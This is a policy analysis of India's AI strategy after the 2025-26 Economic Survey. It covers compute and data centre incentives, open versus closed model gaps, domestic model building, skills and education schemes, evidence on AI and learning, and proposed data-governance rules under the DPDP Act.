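In her budget speech on February 1, 2026, three days after tabling the Survey, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman encouraged data centres on a far larger scale. She proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India. These companies would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

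The tax holiday does address the bottleneck in Box XIV.2, because large foreign cloud companies have their own GPU supplies and capital. But it is hard to reconcile with the economists' warning in paragraph 14.21 that computing infrastructure competes with households and industry for power, finance and water. Data centres that serve customers abroad would use Indian electricity and water, while their foreign owners could decide who gets the computing time. The government could ask for something in return, such as capacity reserved for Indian researchers during a chip shortage.

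A two-decade tax break is also a long commitment for a country that wants to avoid premature lock-in. Parliament can repeal it, but by then companies will have made investments that depend on it, and a sudden repeal would frighten other investors.

By July 2026 the finance ministry was calling for "swifter policy responses and their implementation", which its monthly review described as "vital" to attracting investment, according to Times of Oman's *Finance Ministry flags AI, supply-chain risks, calls for faster policy implementation* (2026). The ministry said developments in AI and the use of supply chains as weapons were reminders of how far India was from "long-term resilience and strategic leverage". The economists had placed resilience in hardware in the final phase of their roadmap, but the review treated it as a current concern. The call for speed was about investment in the whole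 economy, so it did not reverse the advice to leave binding AI rules until last.

On August 31 the government launched Semicon 2.0, a $13.4 billion fund that offers chip designers subsidies of up to 50% and covers 30% of equipment makers' capital spending, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Vaishnaw hopes to make India self-sufficient in chips in about six years. By August the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs 1.64 trillion, and three had begun commercial production. These plants mostly package chips or make older types, so they will do little to increase the supply of advanced GPUs in the next few years.

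### The risk of depending on foreign models

Critics of depending on other countries' AI worry about more than price. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, argued in August 2026 that the countries ahead in computing, frontier models and scientific talent will have "advantages extending far beyond the technology sector", IANS reported. She considers complete autonomy an illusion and wants "strategic agency", the ability to influence standards and "make choices that others must take seriously". For that, she thinks India needs real competence of its own in critical areas and partners in Europe, Singapore and the Gulf.

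Nitin Desai, an economist and former United Nations official, puts it more bluntly in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026): "We should not depend on compute from outside our borders". He wants a policy that keeps India from becoming "a loser dependent on others". He also worries about political bias, because a Chinese model refused to answer his question about Tiananmen in 1989. He says the real test of an Indian model is whether Indians use it instead of American and Chinese ones.

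The finance ministry's economists share much of this worry. In paragraph 14.29, they warn that reliance on foreign multinationals could limit India's diplomatic choices, and they expect governments to use AI as a bargaining tool, as they already do with semiconductors. But they write that complete self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor efficient". The remaining dispute is over how capable India's own models have to be.

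Whether small models are enough depends on which danger India wants to guard against. A small model stored in India is a good defence against a foreign supplier cutting off access, because nobody abroad can switch it off. It may be no defence against a rival with better AI. A model that reads X-rays only has to do that one task well, but an electricity grid's operators have to keep up with attackers who may be using the most capable agents available, so the standard they must meet rises as the best AI improves.

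Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes the economic version of this point. He argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, "keeping open models in a state of perpetual catch-up", but that the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open model can do it. In the newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation, and this success to bring more investment in efficient models for particular fields. That supports the economists' strategy for routine work in banks, farms and government offices, but not for work that needs the most capable models.

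### How far open models lag

The economists based their optimism about open models on a 2024 report from the research group Epoch AI, which put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has since narrowed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

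On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

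Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will do on an Indian ministry's own problems.

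Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If a closed model completes a 12-hour task half the time, an open model should do the same on a task of about seven hours. This gap can matter a great deal to people using agents, but it is unimportant for most office work, and Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours.

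Open weights reduce India's dependence on foreign companies without ending it. An Indian hospital that has downloaded a model can keep it for good, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against one. A ban would have forced Indian developers to rely even more on Chinese companies, which already make the strongest open models.

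### Large models trained in India

The government also supports large models. By August 2026 it had agreed to back 20 Indian foundation models: 12 large multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, and eight small language models. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, has presented the models as an answer to people who doubted that India could build them. When he launched Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters, he said that India "won't be second to anybody", according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).

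Sarvam has gone furthest. In March it released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes in its review of notable open-weight releases. In November it launched an improved version of the larger model. According to Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, the new version performs comparably on benchmarks to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and costs Rs 25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, so Sarvam's model competes on price for everyday work, not with frontier models.

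In November, one official gave a more generous estimate, saying that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The official did not name a test. If the figure meant 80% of the top score on Raschka's index, the best of these models would score about 294, below Amazon's Ergo and so at least six months behind the frontier. A percentage of a score is also a poor guide to usefulness, because an agent that completes four-fifths of a task may leave a person with most of the hard part.

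Sarvam now plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. At the end of August, it expected to release the model within six months. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam gave the reason in July, in *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026): "It is important that we have our own ability to build models".

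The economists concede part of this argument. In a footnote to paragraph 14.33, they write that India's current frontier efforts will "definitely" yield valuable process knowledge that will carry over to smaller models. This is the practical knowledge engineers gain by training a large model themselves, such as how to prepare the data or rescue a failing run. They repeat the concession in paragraph 14.99, but their roadmap sets aside no money or computing for acquiring it.

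Chariot-1, a model suite launched in November, is a good example of the approach the Economic Survey proposes. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams in the IndiaAI Mission's model programme, trained it from scratch in India. Its engineers developed a shared alphabet that uses 350 letters to represent 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). This lets a model learn from similarities between languages that look unrelated in writing. Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's system, which reduces the computing power needed to process it. The model also performs 5–8% better on Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

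The Chariot team also trained three sizes of model together, for hardware ranging from data centres to phones, which was 62% faster than training each one separately. Both techniques make small models cheaper or better, and the team could not have developed them just by adapting a finished foreign model. But neither required a frontier budget, so they support training moderate-sized models in India, though not necessarily a trillion-parameter one.

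Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Without a capable large model of its own, India would have to use a foreign one as the teacher, and several American companies forbid customers to build competing models from their output. Open-weight models with permissive licences are an alternative as long as foreign companies keep releasing them.

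The government may soon instruct departments to use Indian models, which so far it has only preferred. Officials told Business Standard in November that it could ask critical departments, in Delhi and in the states, to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely. Defence agencies have a clear reason to comply, and are already developing models for isolated networks. The restriction could seriously hamper other departments, because several of the companies the government selected will need another 12–15 months to release their models. A department could limit the disruption by testing Indian and foreign models on its own work, then excluding the foreign model only where the Indian one is good enough or the security risk outweighs the loss in performance.

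## Skills and education

Developers have used little of the computing power that the IndiaAI Mission offers, possibly because too few people in India know how to train a model. The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26 proposes attracting experienced model-builders, combining paid work with study from class 11 (about age 16), strengthening basic skills in primary schools, and training more people for hands-on jobs (paragraphs 14.41 to 14.52).

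### Learning to build models

People who build AI models need to understand the algorithms and know enough software engineering to make a model run efficiently at scale. The Economic Survey calls much of this "underground knowledge" because people acquire it by building models and rarely write it down. Textbooks are therefore little help when, for example, a training run becomes unstable after three weeks.

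The Economic Survey recommends that India attract people who have worked on large AI models and have them train others. It proposes ways for Indians working abroad to return, fixed-term fellowships, flexible teaching posts for industry experts, and apprenticeships in production teams (paragraph 14.42).

Keeping skilled engineers matters as much as attracting them, as a hypothetical example shows. If India starts with 100 skilled engineers and each one trains four others every two years, with those trained doing the same, it will have 500 after two years and 12,500 after six. If half of all the skilled engineers leave the country at the end of each two-year period, it will have about 1,560 after six years.

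The Economic Survey cites China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which it credits with raising research productivity. That programme gave its recruits generous research grants, but paragraphs 14.41 and 14.42 of the Survey include no funding for returning engineers. The engineers would also need models to work on. If India built only small models, the most valuable part of an engineer's experience at a frontier laboratory would slowly go out of date. The IndiaAI Mission could reduce this problem by reserving some of its unused GPUs for training runs led by returning engineers.

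### How Earn-and-Learn would work

The Economic Survey's main proposal for young people is "Earn-and-Learn", a scheme in which students would do paid work that counts towards their qualifications. The Survey cites research by Liu and colleagues on two centuries of technological change, which suggests that earlier inventions tended to raise demand for highly educated workers, but AI may raise demand for experienced ones. If so, students who wait until graduation to start work will lack the experience employers want.

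Companies and schools would design the placements together, and the government would provide seed money and incentives for employers. India already has most of the administrative systems this requires. Its National Credit Framework counts 30 hours of classroom or practical learning as one credit and a full year as 40 credits. The Academic Bank of Credits keeps each student's total in an online account. The multiple entry and exit rules let a college student leave with a certificate after one year or a diploma after two, and return later to finish the degree.

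A class 11 student who spends one eight-hour day a week at a logistics company for 30 weeks works 240 hours and earns eight credits, a fifth of the year's total. After school, the student could complete a year of college, leave with a certificate, work for two years and return to the second year of the degree. The Economic Survey calls for placements to count towards degrees, but it does not explain how a college should treat credits earned in class 11, which the framework ranks below those from the first year of college.

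The scheme also needs a great many employers. India has well over 1 crore (10 million) students in class 11. If one in ten took a placement, companies would have to offer more than 10 lakh (1 million) places, about as many as the government's main apprenticeship scheme fills in a year across all ages.

AI makes those places more expensive to provide. Suppose the logistics company pays the student Rs 60 an hour and a supervisor, paid Rs 500 an hour, spends two hours a week on training. The placement costs Rs 44,400. If the student's work is worth Rs 100 an hour, the company gets back Rs 24,000, for a net cost of Rs 20,400. If software can do most of the same tasks and the student's work is worth only Rs 20 an hour, the net cost rises to Rs 39,600. The government would then have to nearly double its subsidy to keep the company in the scheme. The company might accept a loss to recruit the student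 later, but a competitor that trained nobody could hire the student instead. The only company scheme the Survey cites is a fellowship for school-leavers at the American software company Palantir, which is too selective to show whether ordinary employers would take part.

Even with enough places, quality would be difficult to control. Hours worked would not distinguish a student who packed parcels for 240 hours from one who spent them learning to plan delivery routes. An employer that receives a subsidy for each student has little reason to report that a student learned nothing, and a teacher who visits twice a year may not notice. Independent tests of students' learning would be a better basis for credits than employers' reports, but the Economic Survey proposes no body to run them.

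The scheme starts in class 11, too late for a child who left school at 14 to work in a repair shop, so it may never reach the students who most need it. Only 52.2% of children of secondary-school age are enrolled at that level, and 17.1% of schools offer secondary education, according to Metro Vaartha's *Need to retain students beyond Class 8*. According to the Ministry of Finance, 91.94% of Indians aged 14–18 have had no skills training and another 7.09% have learned informally, which leaves less than 1% with any other kind of training.

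Most Indians work informally, and the country's unincorporated businesses outside farming average fewer than two workers each. The owner of a repair shop may be an excellent teacher but is unlikely to design a course with a university or keep records of credits. The Survey mentions the recognition of prior learning, in which an assessor tests and certifies skills a person already has. This would suit a boy working in a repair shop better than a placement, because he could earn credits for what he had learned without finding a new employer.

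### Primary schools and hands-on work

For primary schools, the Economic Survey recommends literacy, numeracy, reasoning, communication and curiosity over early technical training (paragraph 14.48). It expects AI to take over routine mental work, so adults will need to judge AI's output, which is hard to do without knowing the subject. In Box XIV.4, the Survey compares AI to a powerful ship that needs a knowledgeable captain, and treats wide reading as part of a worker's daily job. Teaching basic skills first is a sensible precaution, because the tools schools teach today may be obsolete in ten years and a child who reads well can learn new ones later. But the Survey also concedes in the box that AI "raises the threshold" for a meaningful contribution, which puts people who are just starting out at a disadvantage.

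The education ministry had already announced in October 2025 that schools would teach AI and computational thinking from class 3, starting in the 2026–27 school year. This is compatible with the Survey's plan if eight-year-olds learn to break a problem into steps, but conflicts with it if the new lessons take time from reading in schools where many children are already behind.

The Economic Survey also proposes mapping skilled jobs outside offices that employers struggle to fill, with training and help for people who move to take them. Its examples include nurses, carers for the elderly, physiotherapists, electricians, metalworkers and cooks. It forecasts that India's dependency ratio will double in the next decade, which seems far too fast. Official projections put the number of people aged 60 and over at about 16 for every 100 aged 15–59 in 2021 and 20 in 2031, a rise of about a quarter.

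Demand for care will still grow, but vacancies can have causes other than a shortage of trained people. Many Indian nurses emigrate for better pay, and a public hospital cannot hire more nurses until the state government funds the posts. The map would therefore need to include wages and budgets as well as vacancies.

### The evidence for "cognitive atrophy"

The Economic Survey bases its plan for education partly on the claim, drawn from the MIT and Microsoft studies, that relying on AI contributes to "cognitive atrophy" and weakens critical thinking. Atrophy is the loss of an ability that a person once had. To show it, researchers would have to measure how well people think without AI before and after some of them had used it for a long time, which neither study did.

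In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18 to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person completed three sessions in the same group while scalp electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity. Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different electrodes are related, was strongest in people without tools and weakest in those using ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

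In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and Kosmyna's team found reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which they interpreted as under-engagement. This is the closest either study comes to evidence of atrophy, but lack of practice could also explain it. The people who had written without tools had already done so three times, while the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment. Practice could therefore have created a gap between the groups without anyone getting worse.

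In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of its comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. They also pointed out that the study counted a brain connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. The search-engine group did as well at quoting as the group without tools, which fits poorly with the theory that mental effort declines steadily as people get more outside help.

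The MIT team was more cautious than the economists. On its *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page, the team describes the results as preliminary and warns that they may not apply to other tasks, AI models or groups of people. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to use words such as "harm", "damage" or "brain rot" about the research, and the word "atrophy" is hard to reconcile with that request.

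The Microsoft study is larger but measures something different. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The share of relevant examples in which they found the mental work easier with AI ranged from 55% for evaluating information to 79% for understanding it.

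People who trusted AI more to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

These are correlations from a single survey with no comparison group, so they cannot show whether trust in AI makes people think less or whether people trust AI most with tasks that need little thought. Many participants skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial, such as a social media post. Lee and colleagues note that people who reported "less effort" might be thinking just as hard with better support, handing the thinking to AI, thinking less, or confusing critical thinking with mental effort in general. They warn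 that abilities can deteriorate without regular practice, but they take this from earlier research on automation.

### What students learn with AI

Better evidence appeared in 2026. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 that were strong enough to test cause and effect. Of these, 42 examined AI tools for students. The reviewers concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. Some of the studies they describe show the difference:

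| Students | How they used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in Brazil | To prepare a presentation | Finished sooner but scored lower on a surprise test of the concepts |
| Beginner programmers in Canada | To generate complete solutions | Did well on the task but understood little of the code |
| College students in the United States | To draft essays | Wrote better essays with AI, but the gain disappeared on a later unaided essay |
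| College students in the United States | To learn unfamiliar material | Did better on tests without AI |
| High-school students in the United States | To study with an interactive tool in place of a digital textbook | Did better immediately and several days later |

Another study compared maths problems written as text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students on an American learning platform spent less time practising text problems than graph problems. They also did worse on text problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. The comparison is persuasive because a general decline in effort or teaching would probably have affected both kinds.

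These results support the claim that students who let AI do their practice can fail to learn what the practice was meant to teach, which is narrower than a claim of atrophy, the loss of skills people already have. Atrophy would give the government reason to limit AI use by adults as well. If the main problem is missed practice, schools can do much of what is needed by setting some work without AI and testing students unaided. The same problem could arise in Earn-and-Learn, where a trainee programmer could use AI to deliver working code all year and understand very little of it.

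The long-term effect of AI on learning is unknown. The longest follow-ups that showed lasting gains came only three days to a week after the lesson, and most of the new studies involved college students. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that almost all the uses of AI came with caveats. According to *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026), a Harvard resource based on those studies reports that the effects vary with a child's age and the skill involved. A rule that suits class 11 may therefore be wrong for class 3.

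The economists' fear of a lasting decline could still prove correct. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) and raised the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate work to AI lose the ability to do it alone and then delegate more. The survey did not demonstrate this cycle, but it found that older and more experienced students were not necessarily more responsible users, so schools cannot assume that teenagers will grow out of bad habits.

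Walker and colleagues found that AI suggestions helped teachers give more and better feedback without spending more time. But in one trial, a general teaching chatbot lowered achievement among students of weaker teachers, perhaps because those teachers were less able to judge its advice. Indian officials who hope to use AI to make up for poor teaching should test whether a tool has this effect before expanding it.

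### Government measures in 2026

The government acted first on care work. In her February budget speech, Sitharaman promised to train 1.5 lakh (150,000) caregivers in the coming year and add 1 lakh allied health professionals, such as radiology and operating-theatre technicians, over five years. She also proposed a standing committee on the path from education to employment that would, among other tasks, assess how AI affects jobs and skills.

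Training in AI runs mainly through the IndiaAI Mission. By late July the government had approved 543 data labs, according to ANI. This figure does not show how many people the labs have trained. The labs are meant to teach basic data work, such as labelling examples for AI models, mostly in smaller cities. Labelling is a risky skill to specialise in, because AI models can increasingly do it.

The IndiaAI Mission's original budget set aside about Rs 883 crore for skills, or 8.5% of the total, against about Rs 4,564 crore for computing. The Economic Survey wants its proposed AI Economic Council to give skills policy equal standing, and this split is far from that, although a rupee may achieve more when spent on teaching than on chips. The mission funds fellowships for students from undergraduate to doctoral level, and in November 2025 it launched a free 4.5-hour course that aims to introduce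 1 crore people to AI. The course can teach people to use a chatbot sensibly, but learning to rescue a failing training run would take months of working beside an engineer who has done it.

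## Data rules for companies that train on Indian data

The finance ministry's economists think India can bargain with its data, which AI developers need along with computing power and skilled people. More than 100 crore (1 billion) people in the country have access to broadband, and companies can train AI on what these people write, say and buy. Paragraphs 14.61 to 14.80 and Box XIV.6 of the Economic Survey 2025-26 propose rules for these companies in more detail than any other regulation in the chapter. The economists want to keep data moving across borders, let Indian regulators oversee large-scale use of Indians' personal data wherever it happens, and keep more of the resulting value in India.

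The Economic Survey predicts that India's data will become more valuable as developers run out of human-written text. It also says that models collapse when developers train them on synthetic data, meaning text or images that other models produced. The study it cites covers only models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. Training small models on larger ones' answers often works well, so synthetic data can replace some human data. But it is a poor substitute for information that nobody has put online, such as how farmers in one district describe a sick plant.

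### How the rules would work

Regulators would start by classifying data by sensitivity and economic use. One person's grocery order is not very sensitive, but the orders of 10 crore people could teach a model a great deal about Indian consumers. The Economic Survey therefore proposes separate treatment for large sets of behavioural, transactional and inferred data. Inferred data is what a company works out about people, such as a guess, based on a customer's shopping, that she is pregnant. Low-risk data could continue to move freely.

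The heavier duties would apply only above certain thresholds. Paragraph 14.72 suggests four triggers: a large number of Indian users, use of the data to train general-purpose models, significant revenue from services built on Indian data, and reliance on public-sector or regulated datasets. It gives no figures. Start-ups, research institutions and companies developing Indian "sovereign" models would have lighter duties.

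A company above the thresholds could process data abroad, but it would have to keep an up-to-date "mirrored" copy of the relevant datasets and "derived artefacts" in India. The copy is meant to prevent companies from escaping Indian oversight by working offshore. The Survey does not define derived artefacts. The duty is modest if the term covers only cleaned or labelled data, but if it includes trained models, a foreign developer would have to store a copy of its most valuable asset in India. That would fit badly with paragraph 14.76, where the Survey calls controlling the location of a model's parameters increasingly impractical.

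The company would also have to keep the data traceable, through technical systems and contracts that let regulators see where the data came from and what the company used it for. A regulator that found misuse could order the company to delete the data, retrain the model or stop using it. The Survey proposes export restrictions on models trained on Indian data only in narrow, high-risk categories.

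Companies that earn substantial sums from Indian data would also contribute to Indian AI, by choosing from a menu:

- training or fine-tuning models in India for regional or sector-specific problems
- paying for Indian AI research, in proportion to revenue from services built on Indian data
- giving data, computing power or money to certified public data trusts
- supporting laboratories, skills programmes, university courses or joint projects with firms based in India.

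The menu lets companies choose the contribution they can most easily spare, but the Economic Survey does not explain how to compare the options. One company might offer Indian universities a course it has already made for other countries, at almost no cost, while a competitor pays Rs 20 crore for research. The government would need a common measure, such as spending beyond what the company had already planned, but companies could easily exaggerate that figure.

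### Two companies under the rules

Suppose a foreign developer has 5 crore (50 million) Indian users, earns Rs 2,000 crore a year from them, and uses their conversations to train a general-purpose model abroad. Suppose also that a start-up in Nagpur diagnoses crop diseases from leaf photos, which 40,000 farmers send in with their phone numbers and field locations.

| Step | Foreign developer | Crop-diagnosis start-up |
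|---|---|---|
| Data category | Behavioural and inferred data on a large scale, including some health and financial details | Leaf photos (low risk); phone numbers and locations (personal) |
| Thresholds crossed | Users, general-purpose training and revenue | None, unless it relies on public-sector data |
| Mirrored copy | Yes | Probably not |
| Traceability | Records linking each dataset to each training run | Basic records |
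| Contribution | At least one option from the menu | None |

Storage would cost the developer little. If each user's conversations take up 10 megabytes, the copy would be 500 terabytes. At an assumed price of Rs 2,000 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost Rs 1.2 crore a year, or 0.06% of the developer's Indian revenue. Voice and video would take up far more space, and securing the copy might cost more than storing it, but a company this size could afford both.

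The start-up is harder to classify. If it improves its diagnoses with a state government's soil records, it relies on a public-sector dataset, which is one of the four triggers. The IndiaAI Mission built its AIKosh platform to encourage this kind of use. The Survey promises start-ups lighter duties in the same paragraph but does not explain which provision takes priority. The foreign developer could also buy the start-up's data. The duties would then have to pass to the buyer, or large companies could avoid the rules by getting small ones to collect data for them.

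### Access as leverage

The economists want to enforce much of this by controlling access to public datasets, programmes and contracts, and to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Companies that choose to work in certified Indian data centres would also face fewer audits and get faster clearances.

The foreign developer would comply if the benefits were worth more than the cost. Suppose compliance, including the developer's contribution, costs Rs 30 crore a year. If the developer has a 20% chance of winning government contracts that would earn it Rs 100 crore, the chance to bid is worth Rs 20 crore, which is not enough on its own. If public datasets are worth another Rs 15 crore, the benefits total Rs 35 crore and the developer would comply.

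This incentive would weaken if other government policies made it harder for foreign developers to win public contracts. In November 2026, officials were considering whether to ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models. If such a policy cut the developer's chance of winning contracts to 5%, access would be worth only Rs 20 crore in total, and the developer would do better to refuse.

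Fewer audits are also an odd reward for using an Indian data centre. Inspectors can reach a data centre in Pune more easily than one in Singapore, but a company can misuse health records just as easily in either place.

The Economic Survey does not make clear whether these duties would bind every large company or only those that want access. Paragraph 14.71 calls the mirrored copy a "requirement", but four paragraphs later the economists say they want to avoid coercion. Their roadmap suggests that rules on data categories and audits would be binding from the first phase, while incentives would encourage contributions.

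### Whether a mirrored copy is localisation

Data localisation means requiring companies to store or process data inside a country. In Box XIV.6, the economists respond to the objection that their proposal is localisation by stressing that it would not require domestic processing. That is true, but it would require companies to keep a copy of the data in India, which is still localisation of storage, and the economists put the proposal under the heading "Incentivising Localisation".

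The Economic Survey's mirror rule is a mild form of data localisation. It would let a company keep another copy of its data anywhere, whereas the Reserve Bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store payment data only in India. The mirror rule resembles one in the draft data protection bill of 2018, which would have required companies to keep at least one "serving copy" of personal data in India. Parliament left that requirement out of the DPDP Act in 2023, so a mirror rule would bring back an idea the government had dropped.

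The government has already given itself a stronger power. Rule 13 of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) requires "significant data fiduciaries" to keep inside India any personal data that the government specifies after advice from a committee. A data fiduciary is anyone who decides why and how to process personal data, and the government can designate the most important ones as significant. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, classifies this as data localisation. A mirrored copy would be gentler if the government used it instead of this power, but the economists do not propose giving the power up.

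An up-to-date copy may also be the wrong evidence. An investigator studying a model from January needs the data the company used then, but the copy changes whenever the company updates the original. The company would therefore need to keep an unchanged copy for each training run, including data that some users had since asked it to delete.

### What the DPDP Act can support

The economists want to introduce the data categories through rules under the DPDP Act. But the government can only make rules that carry out the Act's purposes and are "not inconsistent" with it, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 40 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). Those purposes are to protect people's personal data and allow lawful processing, and they do not include keeping economic value in India.

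The best legal basis for such rules is section 10 of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, which covers "significant data fiduciaries". The government can give companies this status based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, the risk to people's rights and the security of the state. These companies must appoint a data protection officer based in India, hire an independent auditor, and take any other measures, consistent with the Act, that the rules prescribe.

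| Proposed duty | Possible basis in the Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and impact assessments | Section 10 | Good |
| Tracing data into training runs | "Other measures" in section 10 | Fairly good, but only for personal data |
| Mirrored copy | "Other measures" in section 10 | Arguable |
| Deleting data | Sections 8 and 12 | Good for stored data, unclear for trained models |
| Retraining or suspending a model | Binding directions from the Data Protection Board (section 27) | Untested |
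| Contributions from the menu | None | Needs a new law or voluntary terms |

The contributions have the weakest legal basis. India's constitution allows taxes only by authority of law, so a ministry could not impose a revenue-based payment through its rules if that payment is not in the Act. It could still make contributions a condition of access to public data.

The Act also excludes much of the data that developers train on. It does not cover information that cannot identify anyone, such as the start-up's leaf photos or properly anonymised shopping records. It also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, such as a blogger's posts about her own life. It covers processing abroad only if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in India. It therefore covers the foreign developer with 5 crore Indian users, but probably not one that collected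 text from Indian websites and had no customers in India.

Rules under the Act could therefore support audits and traceability for large companies that hold personal data. The rest of the framework would need an amendment or a wider AI law. MeitY's consultation paper on such a law was behind schedule in early December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

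### What the rules contain and when they start

The DPDP Rules followed a consultation that drew 6,915 responses, according to PIB, the government's press office. Several of the rules bear on AI training:

- A request for consent must list the personal data involved and state the specific purpose, so a company that relies on consent to train a model on users' chats has to tell them.
- Companies must keep personal data and logs of how they processed it for at least a year, even if the user deletes her account.
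- Significant data fiduciaries must carry out an audit and an impact assessment every year, and check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights.

The logs would give regulators part of the traceability that the economists want. But a model can stay in use for more than a year, and by then the company may have erased the record of the data used to train it.

The rules start in three stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board and let the government make rules took effect in November 2025. Registration of consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. Most duties start in mid-May 2027, including those on consent, security, erasure and significant data fiduciaries. MeitY could write audit rules for AI training now, but unless it changed the timetable, companies would not have to follow them until 16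 months after the Survey appeared, so the "first phase" of the roadmap cannot be very quick.

Some companies are acting as if the rules on foreign transfers already applied. In September 2026, Dhumal's *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* described how lawyers were rewriting contracts to meet them. When the rules start, companies will be able to send personal data to any country the government has not restricted. The government had not yet published a list of restricted countries at that time. Sector rules such as the Reserve Bank's will still apply.

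The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, aimed to comply with the DPDP rules by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported that a government order in October clarified the duties on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. Penalties can reach Rs 250 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner*. For the foreign developer in the example, that is an eighth of its yearly revenue from India.

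### Deleting data from a trained model

A company can easily delete a person's record from a database, but removing the record's influence from a trained model is much harder, because training changes billions of parameters slightly for each example and no single parameter contains the record. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the data.

Suppose the foreign developer's model cost Rs 4,000 crore to train. If one in every thousand Indian users asked for deletion each month, the developer would receive 50,000 requests a month and could not retrain for each one. It could instead split the training data into 20 equal parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If one hospital group's records were all in a single part, the developer could remove them by retraining only that part's model, for about Rs 200 crore. But 50,000 requests from random users would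 almost certainly affect all 20 parts, so the developer would save nothing. Models trained on small parts of the data also tend to be worse, which makes the method unattractive for general-purpose models.

A developer can also train a finished model to stop revealing certain information. This costs far less, but researchers have often recovered information that such methods seemed to remove. A regulator might accept the method for an ordinary request, but it would be too weak for stolen medical records.

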